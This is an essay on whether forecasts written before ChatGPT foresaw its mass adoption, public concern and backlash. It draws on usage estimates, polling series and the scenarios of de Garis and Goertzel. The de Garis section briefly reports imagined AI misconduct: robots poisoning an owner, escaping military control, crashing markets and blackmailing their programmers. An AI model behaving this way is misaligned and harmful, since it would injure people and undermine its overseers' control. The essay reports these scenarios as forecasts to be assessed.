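# How scenarios written before ChatGPT foresaw its mass adoption and the public reaction

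## ChatGPT's launch and the size of its audience

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a computer program that replies in ordinary language to messages people type on a website or in an app. The San Francisco company OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. Two months later, analysts at the Swiss bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users. During 2023, artificial intelligence (AI) and its dangers became topics on front pages, in legislatures and in open letters.

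Forecasts of AI go back decades, and most deal with what the machines would be able to do. A smaller number also predicted whether ordinary people would use the machines, get excited about them, grow afraid or organise against them. The AI researchers Hugo de Garis and Ben Goertzel expected a public awakening, in which many people across a society quickly come to see advanced AI as real and important. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the risks of AI, argued that no event would raise the alarm. The blogger Scott Alexander predicted in 2018 that public concern would stay as it was, and in 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a story of the coming years that included a chatbot boom. They all wrote before ChatGPT existed, so their predictions can be fairly tested against what happened afterwards.

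### A free website

The ChatGPT website ran on a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. OpenAI (2022) announced the site as a free "research preview" to collect feedback on the program's strengths and weaknesses. The model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. To make it conversational, OpenAI had people write sample dialogues and rank alternative answers, then trained the model towards the answers they ranked higher. OpenAI warned in the announcement that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible-sounding answers that were wrong.

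Little of ChatGPT's technology was new, but anyone could now open it in a browser and talk to it. On 5 December, five days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted that ChatGPT had passed one million users that day, in a tweet reproduced in The Tech Outlook's *ChatGPT launched on Wednesday already crosses 1 million users!* According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT breaks user records*, reaching one million users had taken OpenAI's earlier language model GPT-3 about 24 months, the programming assistant Copilot about six months and the image generator DALL-E 2 about two and a half months. GPT-3 was closely related to ChatGPT, but it is a poor comparison because OpenAI had let people in by stages.

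A tweet from the head of the company is weak evidence by itself. Better evidence comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists with access to the company's records. It reports more than one million registered users by 5 December 2022.

### Where the 100 million came from

UBS published its estimate in a research note on 1 February 2023. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023), a Reuters story published by Inquirer Business, quoted the UBS analysts: "We cannot recall a faster ramp in a consumer internet app." It also compared ChatGPT's two months with nine months for the video app TikTok and two and a half years for Instagram.

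The note used Similarweb's estimates of website traffic and counted a month's unique visitors as that month's active users. Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly reached 100 million users in January* gives the estimate for the first month as 57 million. Wodecki (2023), in *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*, gives 123 million for January, up 116% from the month before. The two figures are consistent, and the January estimate is above the widely quoted 100 million.

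Similarweb counts each device identifier as one unique visitor, using anonymous traffic data from devices that carry its consumer software. It adds desktop and mobile visitors together without removing duplicates, according to its help page *Unique Visitors*, so someone who tried ChatGPT on an office computer and again on a phone counts twice. The company's post on the UBS study, Carr's *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits*, includes a disclaimer that the data include estimates and extrapolations. Carr also mentions that the overloaded site was turning people away with error notices. A person who saw only the notice would presumably still count as a visitor.

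The UBS estimate is not an independently audited count from OpenAI's login records, and a rival figure was much lower. The New York Times reported in February 2023, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day. The software developer Simon Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, thought this far more reliable than the Similarweb figure. The UBS estimate is about four times the Times's figure for users. Carr gives about 25 million visits a day for the week in which UBS published, five times the Times's figure.

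Some of the gap between the estimates may come from different definitions of a user. A Pew Research Center poll found that 14% of American adults had tried ChatGPT by March 2023, or about 36 million people in one country. That fits the higher estimate better, although the poll counted everyone who had ever tried the site and was taken some weeks later. Several tens of millions of people probably used ChatGPT in January 2023, and 100 million is possible.

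Most of ChatGPT's visitors in January 2023 were trying it out. If 13 million people visited on an average day that month, as UBS estimated, and 123 million visited over the whole month, then the average visitor came on about three days.

### Was it the fastest-growing app in history?

ChatGPT probably did not set the record for fastest user growth, though it came close. Korzekwa (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, checked the claim for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. He traced it to UBS analysts, who had said only that they could not recall a faster case. News reports had turned this into a record. He then looked up how long other services had taken and found that a widely shared chart had left out the phone game Pokémon GO.

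| Service | Launch | Days to 100 million | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 2004 | 1,608 | monthly users |
| Twitter | 2006 | 1,903 | monthly users |
| Instagram | 2010 | 854 | monthly users |
| Pokémon GO | 2016 | 27 | downloads |
| ChatGPT | 2022 | 61 | monthly users |

The last column matters because downloads run higher than monthly users. Some people install a game and never open it again, so the comparison favours Pokémon GO. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, calls the example debatable for this reason. Korzekwa also filled some gaps in the data by assuming exponential growth between known points, and he spent only a day or two on the exercise. But Pokémon GO took 27 days and ChatGPT took 61, and it would take a lot of unused downloads to account for that wide a gap. Adjusting for growth in the number of internet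 users doesn't restore ChatGPT's record either. That number less than doubled between 2016 and 2022, and the increase gave ChatGPT more potential users.

Even if ChatGPT held the record for fastest user growth in January 2023, Threads, a short-message app from Facebook's owner Meta, had beaten it by November, according to Mezha's *OpenAI estimates that ChatGPT has 100 million users per week* (2023).

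Korzekwa also searched for news articles that mentioned ChatGPT before its launch and found none, whereas Pokémon GO had months of publicity before it came out. This matters more than the ranking for judging forecasts, because forecasters had no advertising campaign to alert them to ChatGPT. Its success seems to have surprised OpenAI too.

### The audience since

Growth was uneven at first. Visits to the ChatGPT website fell by 9.7% in June 2023, by Similarweb's estimate, and Fortune (2023) raised the possibility that people were tiring of chatbots. In November 2023 Altman announced 100 million weekly users. A weekly count is stricter than the monthly count of 100 million reported for January, so the matching figures don't mean that growth had stopped. Someone who visits once a month is counted in every monthly total but in only about one weekly total in four.

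Chatterji and colleagues report that ChatGPT had almost 350 million weekly users two years after its launch and more than 700 million by the end of July 2025, which they put at nearly 10% of the world's adults. OpenAI had wanted a billion users by the end of 2025 and reached that goal about seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). The total it announced on 31 July 2026, more than a billion active users, covered all its products, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). ChatGPT was the main one. The latest figures, from a press briefing in early December 2026, are about 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users and more than 100 million paying subscriptions among consumers and businesses (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026).

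These counts come from OpenAI's own systems, which makes them better than the 2023 estimates, but they too overstate the number of people, as Chatterji and colleagues note in a footnote. One person may hold several accounts, and OpenAI counts logged-out visitors by browser cookie, so someone who clears their cookies or uses two devices in the same week is counted more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* adds that it is unclear when OpenAI began including logged-out visitors in its public totals, and that nobody has a reliable estimate of how many distinct people the 1.2 billion represents. Even after a generous discount for duplicates, the total is roughly a tenth of the world's population.

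If mass adoption means use by a large share of ordinary people, it happened later than January 2023, the date usually given. A hundred million users was between 1 and 2% of the world's adults. These early users were also unrepresentative, since about 80% of active users in the first months had typically masculine first names. That share fell to 48% by June 2025. Epoch AI estimates that weekly use reached 10% of the American population just under two years after launch and 30% about six months after that. Extrapolating the adoption of older household technologies to 2022 would have suggested about eight years for the first step and more than ten for the second. People were quick to try a chatbot in the winter of 2022–23, but regular use became widespread in 2024 and 2025, so a forecast that put mass use in the middle of the decade was closer than it may look.

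People also started using chatbots largely on their own initiative. By June 2025, 73% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans were unrelated to work. In a poll of American adults for Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), 36% of those who had used AI in the past week had used it for their jobs, but about 18% said their employer gave them a chatbot.

### Four things to check

A forecast about the public can be right or wrong on at least four separate points, so it helps to define a term for each.

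- Mass adoption is use of an AI product by a large share of ordinary people, by their own choice and not through an employer.
- Attention is how much the public, the press and politicians talk about AI, whatever they think of it.
- Risk concern is the share of people who say they are worried about AI, including about catastrophe or human extinction.
- Backlash is organised opposition, such as open letters, protests, lawsuits and calls for a pause or a ban.

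Asking whether someone "saw ChatGPT coming" combines separate questions, because widespread use, public attention and fear don't always occur together. Fortune observed that for a decade before 2022, AI quietly improved the software people used every day without exciting anyone outside the industry. Attention can also arrive without fear. In a JPMorgan Chase survey from the week of the UBS note, more than half of traders named AI and machine learning as the most disruptive force in markets over the next three years, up from 25% a year earlier. *The A.I. revolution is here* (Bove, 2023) reports this alongside soaring prices for AI shares, which many of those traders were presumably buying.

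Backlash takes more effort than concern. Telling a pollster that AI is worrying takes a few seconds, whereas a protest or a lawsuit takes money and months of work, so many people in a country can be worried and do nothing. A few dozen determined people can also sue a company when most of the public is indifferent. An open letter therefore doesn't refute a forecast that the public would never care, and a poll gives little support to a forecast of mass protest.

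Public concern is also hard to predict from adoption. Using a chatbot every day might make advanced AI feel real and therefore frightening, or seem as ordinary as a search engine. Someone could predict the product correctly but expect the wrong effect, and so get the public mood backwards.

Many AI forecasts don't cover protests or public opinion. This gap is sometimes significant, but it is weaker evidence of a mistake than a prediction that there will be no protests.

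### Scenarios and probabilities

The older forecasts also differ in form, which affects how to judge whether they were wrong. A probability forecast gives the chance of a clearly defined event happening by a deadline, for example a 20% chance that some chatbot will have 100 million monthly users before 2024. A single forecast like this is hard to fault, because events with a 20% chance should happen about one time in five, but a long series of them can be scored. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If the event happened, a forecaster who gave it a 20% chance scores 0.64, and one who gave it 90% scores 0.01. Over many questions, forecasters get the best average scores by giving confident probabilities without overstating their confidence.

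A scenario is a narrative of one plausible way the future may unfold. A short, detailed scenario with dates is often called a vignette. Its author need not believe that everything in it will happen, and usually should not. If a story has ten details, each with an independent 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all ten come true is about 11%. Even a good forecaster should therefore be expected to get a couple of details wrong. A single correct detail also proves little, because a story with enough details will get some right by luck. It is fairer to judge a scenario by whether its main plot held up, and whether it did so for the reasons the author gave.

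Scenarios have an advantage over forecasting questions in anticipating how the public will use and react to AI. Someone has to think of a question before anyone can put a probability on it, and forecasting questions about AI have tended to be about what the machines will be able to do and when. An author who has to describe the year 2023 eventually has to consider other matters, such as who is using AI and whether they like it.

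## Public concern and backlash in 2023 and since

Americans became much more concerned about AI in the first half of 2023, and general concern then stayed at that level for three years. Fear of human extinction had faded by late 2024 but returned in 2025, and by September 2026 it was probably higher than in 2023. Organised opposition was small in 2023 and has grown since.

Concern also differs from salience, which is how high people rank AI among the issues that matter to them. Someone can tell a pollster that AI may cause human extinction and still vote based on grocery prices. Very few Americans name AI as a leading problem, even now. Our World in Data, a website that tracks long-run trends, warns that comparable opinion data on AI over long periods are rare. Most of the polls that can be compared over time are American.

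### Ten weeks in spring 2023

In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a stronger model than the one behind the original ChatGPT, eight days earlier. The signatories included well-known AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and, according to the American magazine Reason, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Musk was setting up his own AI company at the time, which made the letter easy to dismiss as a competitor's manoeuvre.

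A week later TIME magazine published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Within days a reporter asked the White House press secretary about the article.

Geoffrey Hinton was harder to dismiss because he had no rival product to protect and no history of campaigning on the subject. He had also shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks, the technique behind all these systems. On 1 May 2023 The New York Times reported that he had left Google to talk freely about the dangers of AI. Two weeks later Sam Altman testified about AI before a Senate subcommittee.

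On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no specific demands, which probably made it easier for company heads to sign than the March letter.

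All this shows how much attention AI was getting from the press and politicians. The March letter was also backlash in the strict sense, because its signatories were organising to stop something. But most of the people involved were specialists or executives, so their signatures aren't evidence of what the wider public thought.

### Worry before ChatGPT

A good deal of public worry about AI predated ChatGPT. In June 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults about machines that could do almost all economically useful work better than a typical person. Of the respondents, 34% expected such machines to be harmful on balance and 26% expected them to be beneficial. The 34% included 12% who chose the worst option, "extremely bad", described in the questionnaire as possibly meaning human extinction. Even so, more respondents supported developing AI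 (41%) than opposed it (22%).

In 2015, a little over four in ten Americans told Monmouth University pollsters they were at least somewhat worried that AI might threaten the existence of the human race. When Monmouth repeated the question in January 2023, two months before the pause letter, the share was 55%.

These figures are evidence that the fear of AI predates ChatGPT and the open letters. The pollsters had put the idea to respondents, many of whom may not have thought about it before or since. Still, a forecaster in 2018 could have found that one American in eight picked the answer that mentioned extinction.

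### A step in general concern

Pew Research Center (2026) provides the best evidence on how opinion changed. It has asked American adults six times, in almost the same words, whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited.

| Dates | More concerned | Equally | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
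| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July – 6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The December 2022 interviews began 12 days after ChatGPT's launch, and concern was one point higher than a year before. The 2021 question was slightly different because it opened with an explanation of AI as computer programs that learn human tasks. Nearly eight months after the December interviews, concern had risen a further 14 points. Most of the people who moved seem to have come from the undecided "equally" group, which shrank by ten points, while the excited group shrank by five.

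So the launch by itself did not frighten people, at least not in the first three weeks. It is hard to say what did, because between the two surveys tens of millions of people tried a chatbot, OpenAI released GPT-4, and all the spring's warnings came out. A survey in February or early March would have helped to separate the product's effect from that of the letters, but Pew didn't run one. Monmouth's 55% in January suggests that some of the rise came before the letters, though its question was about human extinction and Monmouth had last asked it eight years earlier.

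Public concern has barely changed since the summer of 2023. The latest survey wave had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the small movements between 50% and 52% mean little. Use of AI grew fast over the same years. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that by February 2026 about half of American adults used chatbots and roughly a quarter used them every day. Familiarity doesn't seem to have made the public as a whole calmer or more alarmed.

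The flat trend does not show how strongly people feel, because Pew asks whether their concern or their excitement is greater. Someone who was mildly uneasy in 2023 and is terrified now gives the same answer both times. The national average can also stay level while opinion shifts within particular groups. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) describes rising worry and falling excitement among the young, who are often assumed to support the technology.

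### Fear of extinction

Pew asks about AI in daily life. The polling company YouGov has the longest series of polls since ChatGPT's release on fear of an AI catastrophe. On 3 April 2023, twelve days after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%.

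Critics on social media objected that the poll had primed people. Just before the extinction question, respondents had read one about whether AI would overtake human intelligence and another that mentioned the pause letter's "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens a few days later. It dropped the intelligence question and moved the pause question to the end. It also let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did, and listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction. The result was again 46%, so the order of the questions did not explain it.

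The second poll is more useful as evidence of what respondents mean by "concerned". AI came fifth of nine threats, with 46% of Americans at least somewhat concerned that it would end humanity. About two-thirds were concerned about nuclear weapons, and the same share about world war, followed by 53% for a pandemic and 52% for climate change. But 37% were also concerned about an asteroid and 25% about an alien invasion, and some of those concerned about AI were probably giving the same kind of answer as those concerned about aliens. Only 43% were concerned about humanity ending at all, fewer than were concerned about AI ending it, which also suggests that some respondents weren't reporting settled beliefs.

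YouGov has gone on asking the question.

| Dates | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 citizens | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 citizens | 43% |
| 31 March – 2 April 2026 | 1,099 citizens | 45% |

The November 2023 figure comes from another single-day YouGov poll, and the low of 36% comes from MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI*. The figures of 37% for March 2025 and 43% for June are from YouGov (2025), and the spring 2026 figure is from YouGov (2026).

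Each of the smaller polls has a margin of error of about three or four points, so a change of two or three points between neighbouring rows could be chance. The fall from 46% to 36% is too large to be chance, but the change in format may explain part of it. The 2023 polls were short, while the later ones were long surveys about AI in general. The extinction question came 30th in the spring 2026 questionnaire, after pages on jobs, deepfakes and legal liability. The recovery from 36% to 45% is a more reliable finding than the fall because it took place between broadly similar surveys. On this measure, concern peaked in spring 2023 and took three years to return to about that level.

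Other pollsters got higher numbers in 2023 with softer wording. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults, dated 16 May and reported by Reason, 61% said AI could threaten the future of civilisation. That is vaguer and less final than human extinction, and people more readily agree that it could happen.

### Support for a pause

The same April polls asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In the big poll, 69% were in favour and 13% against. YouGov's question had described the open letter and its signatories' fears but not the opposing case, so the second poll randomly assigned respondents different wordings. Support was 57% for a question with no arguments, 61% for the original wording, and 60% for a version that added the critics' case, including the "enormous social and economic benefits" at stake. With about 330 people per version, these differences could be due to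 chance. The larger drop between the polls, from 69% to 61% on identical wording, may reflect the different sample or the letter fading from the news.

A few days later, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) ran its own version with 2,444 adults. According to AI Impacts, after respondents read messages for and against a pause on AI research, 51% supported it and 25% opposed it. In AI Impacts' collection of such polls, support ranges from 49%, for a pause enforced by law, to 80%. AI Impacts cautions that one of the sponsors is an advocacy group and that others may have agendas. More people supported a pause than opposed it in every version, but the margin depended heavily on who was asking and what kind of pause they described.

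In 2023, frequent users of AI were more worried about it than people who never used it. In YouGov's second April poll, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Age explains at least some of this difference, since people under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as people over 65, and early users were young. By June 2025 regular users seemed more optimistic, though the question was broader. Among people who used AI at least weekly, 51% expected it to be good for society and 27% expected it to be bad, while 47% of the whole population expected it to be bad.

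### Do extinction warnings crowd out other worries?

Critics of the 2023 letters said that talk of extinction distracted people from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs. If the public can only worry about so much, the warnings that spring could have shifted concern from these harms to extinction without increasing it overall.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic danger, while others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits. All then reported how worried they were about each kind of risk. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. In every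 group, people worried more about present harms than about extinction.

Hoes concluded in a University of Zurich press release that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically come "at the expense of alertness to present problems". The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and treats claims that one worry distracts from another as generally false.

The experiments support Hoes's version better than the essay's, although participants spent only minutes reading a few headlines. The experiments also do not test the limits on newspapers and legislatures. A front page has room for one lead story and a committee has a fixed number of hearings, so extinction could still push other subjects off the agenda without changing anyone's private opinions. But the result is good evidence that people do not have a fixed amount of worry. This makes the 14-point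 rise in Pew's series easier to understand, since people who began to fear catastrophe in 2023 did not have to stop worrying about deepfakes or their jobs.

Americans seem to worry more about misleading media and job losses from AI than about human extinction. In a spring 2026 YouGov poll, 63% said they were very concerned about AI leading to misleading video and audio, 45% about it replacing human jobs, and 18% about it causing the end of the human race.

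### The most important problem

Every month the polling company Gallup asks Americans by telephone to name the most important problem facing the country, without giving them a list to choose from. In its July 2026 survey of 1,200 adults, 28% named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration and 11% the cost of living (Gallup, 2026). Answers about AI would fall under "advancement of computers/technology", which less than half a percent named in every month from January to July 2026 except April, when 1% did. Some people worried about AI may have named unemployment instead, but only 1% to 3% gave that answer.

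This is a hard test, because people mostly name what is troubling them now, and AI is competing with inflation and wars. Easier tests give higher but still low numbers. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in which 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI and 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all the voters polled, left AI off their list.

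Perhaps many of them did not mean it, as with the alien invasion. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, takes the answers more seriously. He argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see an effect in their own lives, and that opinion can then move very fast. He compares this to the US Supreme Court's 2022 decision to end the constitutional right to abortion. Polls had shown that ending the right would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans.

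Campaigners have had the same difficulty. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work in campaigning or communications, conclude that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. They attribute this to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and the lack of any connection to their daily lives. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health increased concern more. Because their work involves finding effective messages, they have a reason to want one message to be clearly best, but their finding is consistent with both Hoes and Gilardi's and YouGov's.

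The salience of AI appears to have started rising from its low base. In early 2026 the American polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, but had gained more over the previous year than any other issue. AI still ranked well behind the economy and living costs before that November's congressional elections, according to an AP-NORC survey cited in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). But voters had firm views when pollsters asked about AI directly. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), from September, 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI.

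### The second rise

Concern began to rise again in 2025, most clearly on questions about society and jobs. The share of Americans who told YouGov that AI would have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in spring 2026. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% thought development was going too fast by May 2026, and that pessimists about AI's effect on society outnumbered optimists two to one.

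Several polls show growing pessimism about employment. In Pew's surveys, the share expecting fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. In Gallup's, the share expecting job losses over ten years rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026, with the largest rise among people under 30. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) shows the steepest increase, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

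However, workers have not become more afraid for their own jobs. YouGov asks employed Americans whether they are concerned about losing their job, hours or pay to AI. In July 2023, 35% said they were, compared with 36% in spring 2026, and the share barely changed in between. Only 2% of Americans in the latest survey said they had already lost work or pay to AI. People seem to expect others to suffer the losses, which helps to explain why so few treat AI as a pressing political issue.

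Fear of extinction jumped in September 2026, after a series of public warnings from the AI industry. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll with the same main result. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival, though they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Reuters also covered the growing anxiety in September, in *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026).

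These numbers can't be compared with YouGov's 46% from 2023 because the questions differ. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* does compare 2023 with September 2026. Concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%, so a fear that had been about equally common on both sides became partisan. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a similar split later that month, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

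Pollsters took these autumn readings during a burst of news, as they had in April 2023. Fear subsided after that earlier burst, and the autumn figures may fall too. But the rise since 2024 began well before the September warnings, so it is unlikely to disappear entirely. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* shows that worry also grew outside the United States, in Britain, after the same warnings.

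### Organised opposition

Most of the organised opposition of 2023 was about livelihoods. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike from May to September, partly to demand limits on the use of AI. Artists, novelists and The New York Times sued AI companies for training models on their work without permission. These disputes were over pay and control, and winning them would not have stopped the companies from building more powerful systems. Very few people protested against the technology itself. A Dutch software developer founded PauseAI that spring to campaign for a halt to the development of more powerful systems, and a handful of people attended its first demonstration, in Brussels in May.

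Protesters against advanced AI were still few in 2025, but some had become more determined. That September one man went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and others did so outside Google DeepMind's in London. In October FLI published another statement, this time calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, roughly three times as many as signed the 2023 letter, including Hinton, Prince Harry and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon. Signing a web page is easy, so the range of signatories is more informative than the number. FLI also released a survey, Future of Life Institute (2025), in which half of Americans thought advanced AI very likely to cause significant harm if companies developed it without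 proper safeguards. The condition about safeguards makes that statement easy to agree with, and FLI had an interest in the answer.

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, have drawn the most widespread opposition. In a poll that EconoTimes cites, 72% of respondents opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Many of them may object to the noise, water use or electricity bills and have no view on superintelligence. People also dislike having warehouses and power stations built near them. Still, data centres give opponents of AI a visible target that they lacked in 2023, and local planning boards can refuse to approve them.

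People inside the industry have also joined the backlash. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In 2023, the heads of the companies had agreed that extinction was a risk without committing to any remedy.

On 12 November 2026 a group of nonprofits that included Public Citizen, an American consumer organisation, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, Claims Journal reported. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite as evidence the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

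## De Garis and Goertzel: two predictions of a public awakening

Hugo de Garis and Ben Goertzel both predicted a public awakening more than ten years before ChatGPT. De Garis, an Australian-born researcher who built experimental "artificial brains", thought people would grow uneasy as the talking machines in their homes got cleverer with every model, and he expected the awakening to end in a world war. Goertzel was leading a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. He thought a single impressive demonstration would be enough to awaken the public, and he expected research money to follow.

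### Unease among specialists

De Garis predicted in *What If AI Succeeds?* (AI Magazine, 1989) that within one human generation computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has real ones, and that within two, researchers would know how to make them work like a brain. He called the result an "artilect", short for artificial intellect. He thought twenty-first-century politics would then revolve around whether people or artilects should be the dominant species, and he called for a world conference on the question.

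In an essay written that May, *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), he put the decision 20 to 50 years away, or between about 2009 and 2039. He worried that machines able to redesign themselves might not stay friendly, because each redesign could change their attitudes in ways people were not clever enough to foresee. He doubted that a world government would exist in time to enforce a ban, and he expected armies to keep paying for the research because they feared the other side's robot soldiers.

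The worried people in this essay are AI specialists. De Garis compared them to the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom thought hard about the consequences when they learned that the uranium atom could be split. He predicted a bitter, planet-wide conflict over artilects, but the essay includes no consumer product and gives no particular reason why someone outside the field would start to care.

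### How household machines would frighten their owners

By the time he wrote *The Artilect War* (2001), a draft of the book he published in 2005, de Garis had added a consumer product to his prediction. He suggested that in about ten years millions of people would own robots that cleaned, taught, babysat or kept them company, and that these robots would talk "quite well". He expected them to be so useful that everyone on the planet would want one.

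De Garis predicted that owners would at first treat the talking machines as amusing toys with the understanding of a small child, and would joke about their limitations. A few years later they would throw them out and buy new ones that understood more and gave better answers, as they had done with personal computers in the 1980s and 1990s. After several rounds of this, the more reflective owners would notice that the "IQ gap" between people and robots was shrinking each time. De Garis summed up their mood with the question "Just how smart will they let these machines get?" He expected them to begin asking whether the robots could overtake them, whether such robots would be dangerous, and whether someone ought to set a limit.

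De Garis expected warnings to come long before this unease, first from researchers and "techno-visionaries" like himself, whom most people would dismiss as wacky. Journalists would keep the story going in quiet years, but the public would stop listening if it heard the warning too often. Opinion would therefore move when the machines made visible progress. Priests would then preach about the issue, people would raise it at local political meetings, and national politicians would take it up once that was popular and safe.

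He did not expect steady escalation from there, because "the very constancy of the threat will soften its impact." As long as the machines were useful and hurt nobody, he thought, hardly anyone would be motivated to act, and people would get used to living with them.

He thought this lull would end when the machines came close to human intelligence. Governments would appoint advisory boards, opponents would sabotage the companies, and leading researchers would need bodyguards. Even then, most people would put up with smarter machines until one of them did something terrible. De Garis's examples were a household robot poisoning its owner's drink, military robots getting out of control, machines crashing the stock market, and a network of them blackmailing its programmers. After one or more such incidents, the public would force politicians to ban machines above a certain level of intelligence.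 He expected the ban to come slowly because the world economy would depend on the industry. Japan, for instance, might refuse to comply if Korea or China kept building.

This account of a public awakening is much better than the 1990 essay's because it explains what ordinary people would see, why it would worry them and why they might do nothing about it for years.

### Cosmists, Terrans and the war

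De Garis called the people who want to build artilects "Cosmists". They believe humanity is destined to create a higher form of being, and that stopping would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale. The "Terrans" want to forbid artilects because nobody can be sure they wouldn't exterminate humanity. A third group, the "Cyborgs", hope to avoid the choice by adding artificial parts to their own brains. De Garis thought Terrans would hate the Cyborgs as much as they hated the machines, because a person whose brain was almost entirely artificial would be an artilect in disguise.

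De Garis gave a shorter version of the story in a 2008 paper, also called *The Artilect War*. He wrote it for the first conference on AGI, whose proceedings Goertzel co-edited. In this version, political parties form around the issue as the IQ gap narrows. Alarm turns to panic, and people assassinate the heads of brain-building companies and burn down robot factories. The Terrans know they must act before artilects exist, because afterwards they would lose. They seize the global government that de Garis thought likely by mid-century and start killing Cosmists, who expected the attack and have armed themselves. The war comes late in the century and kills billions.

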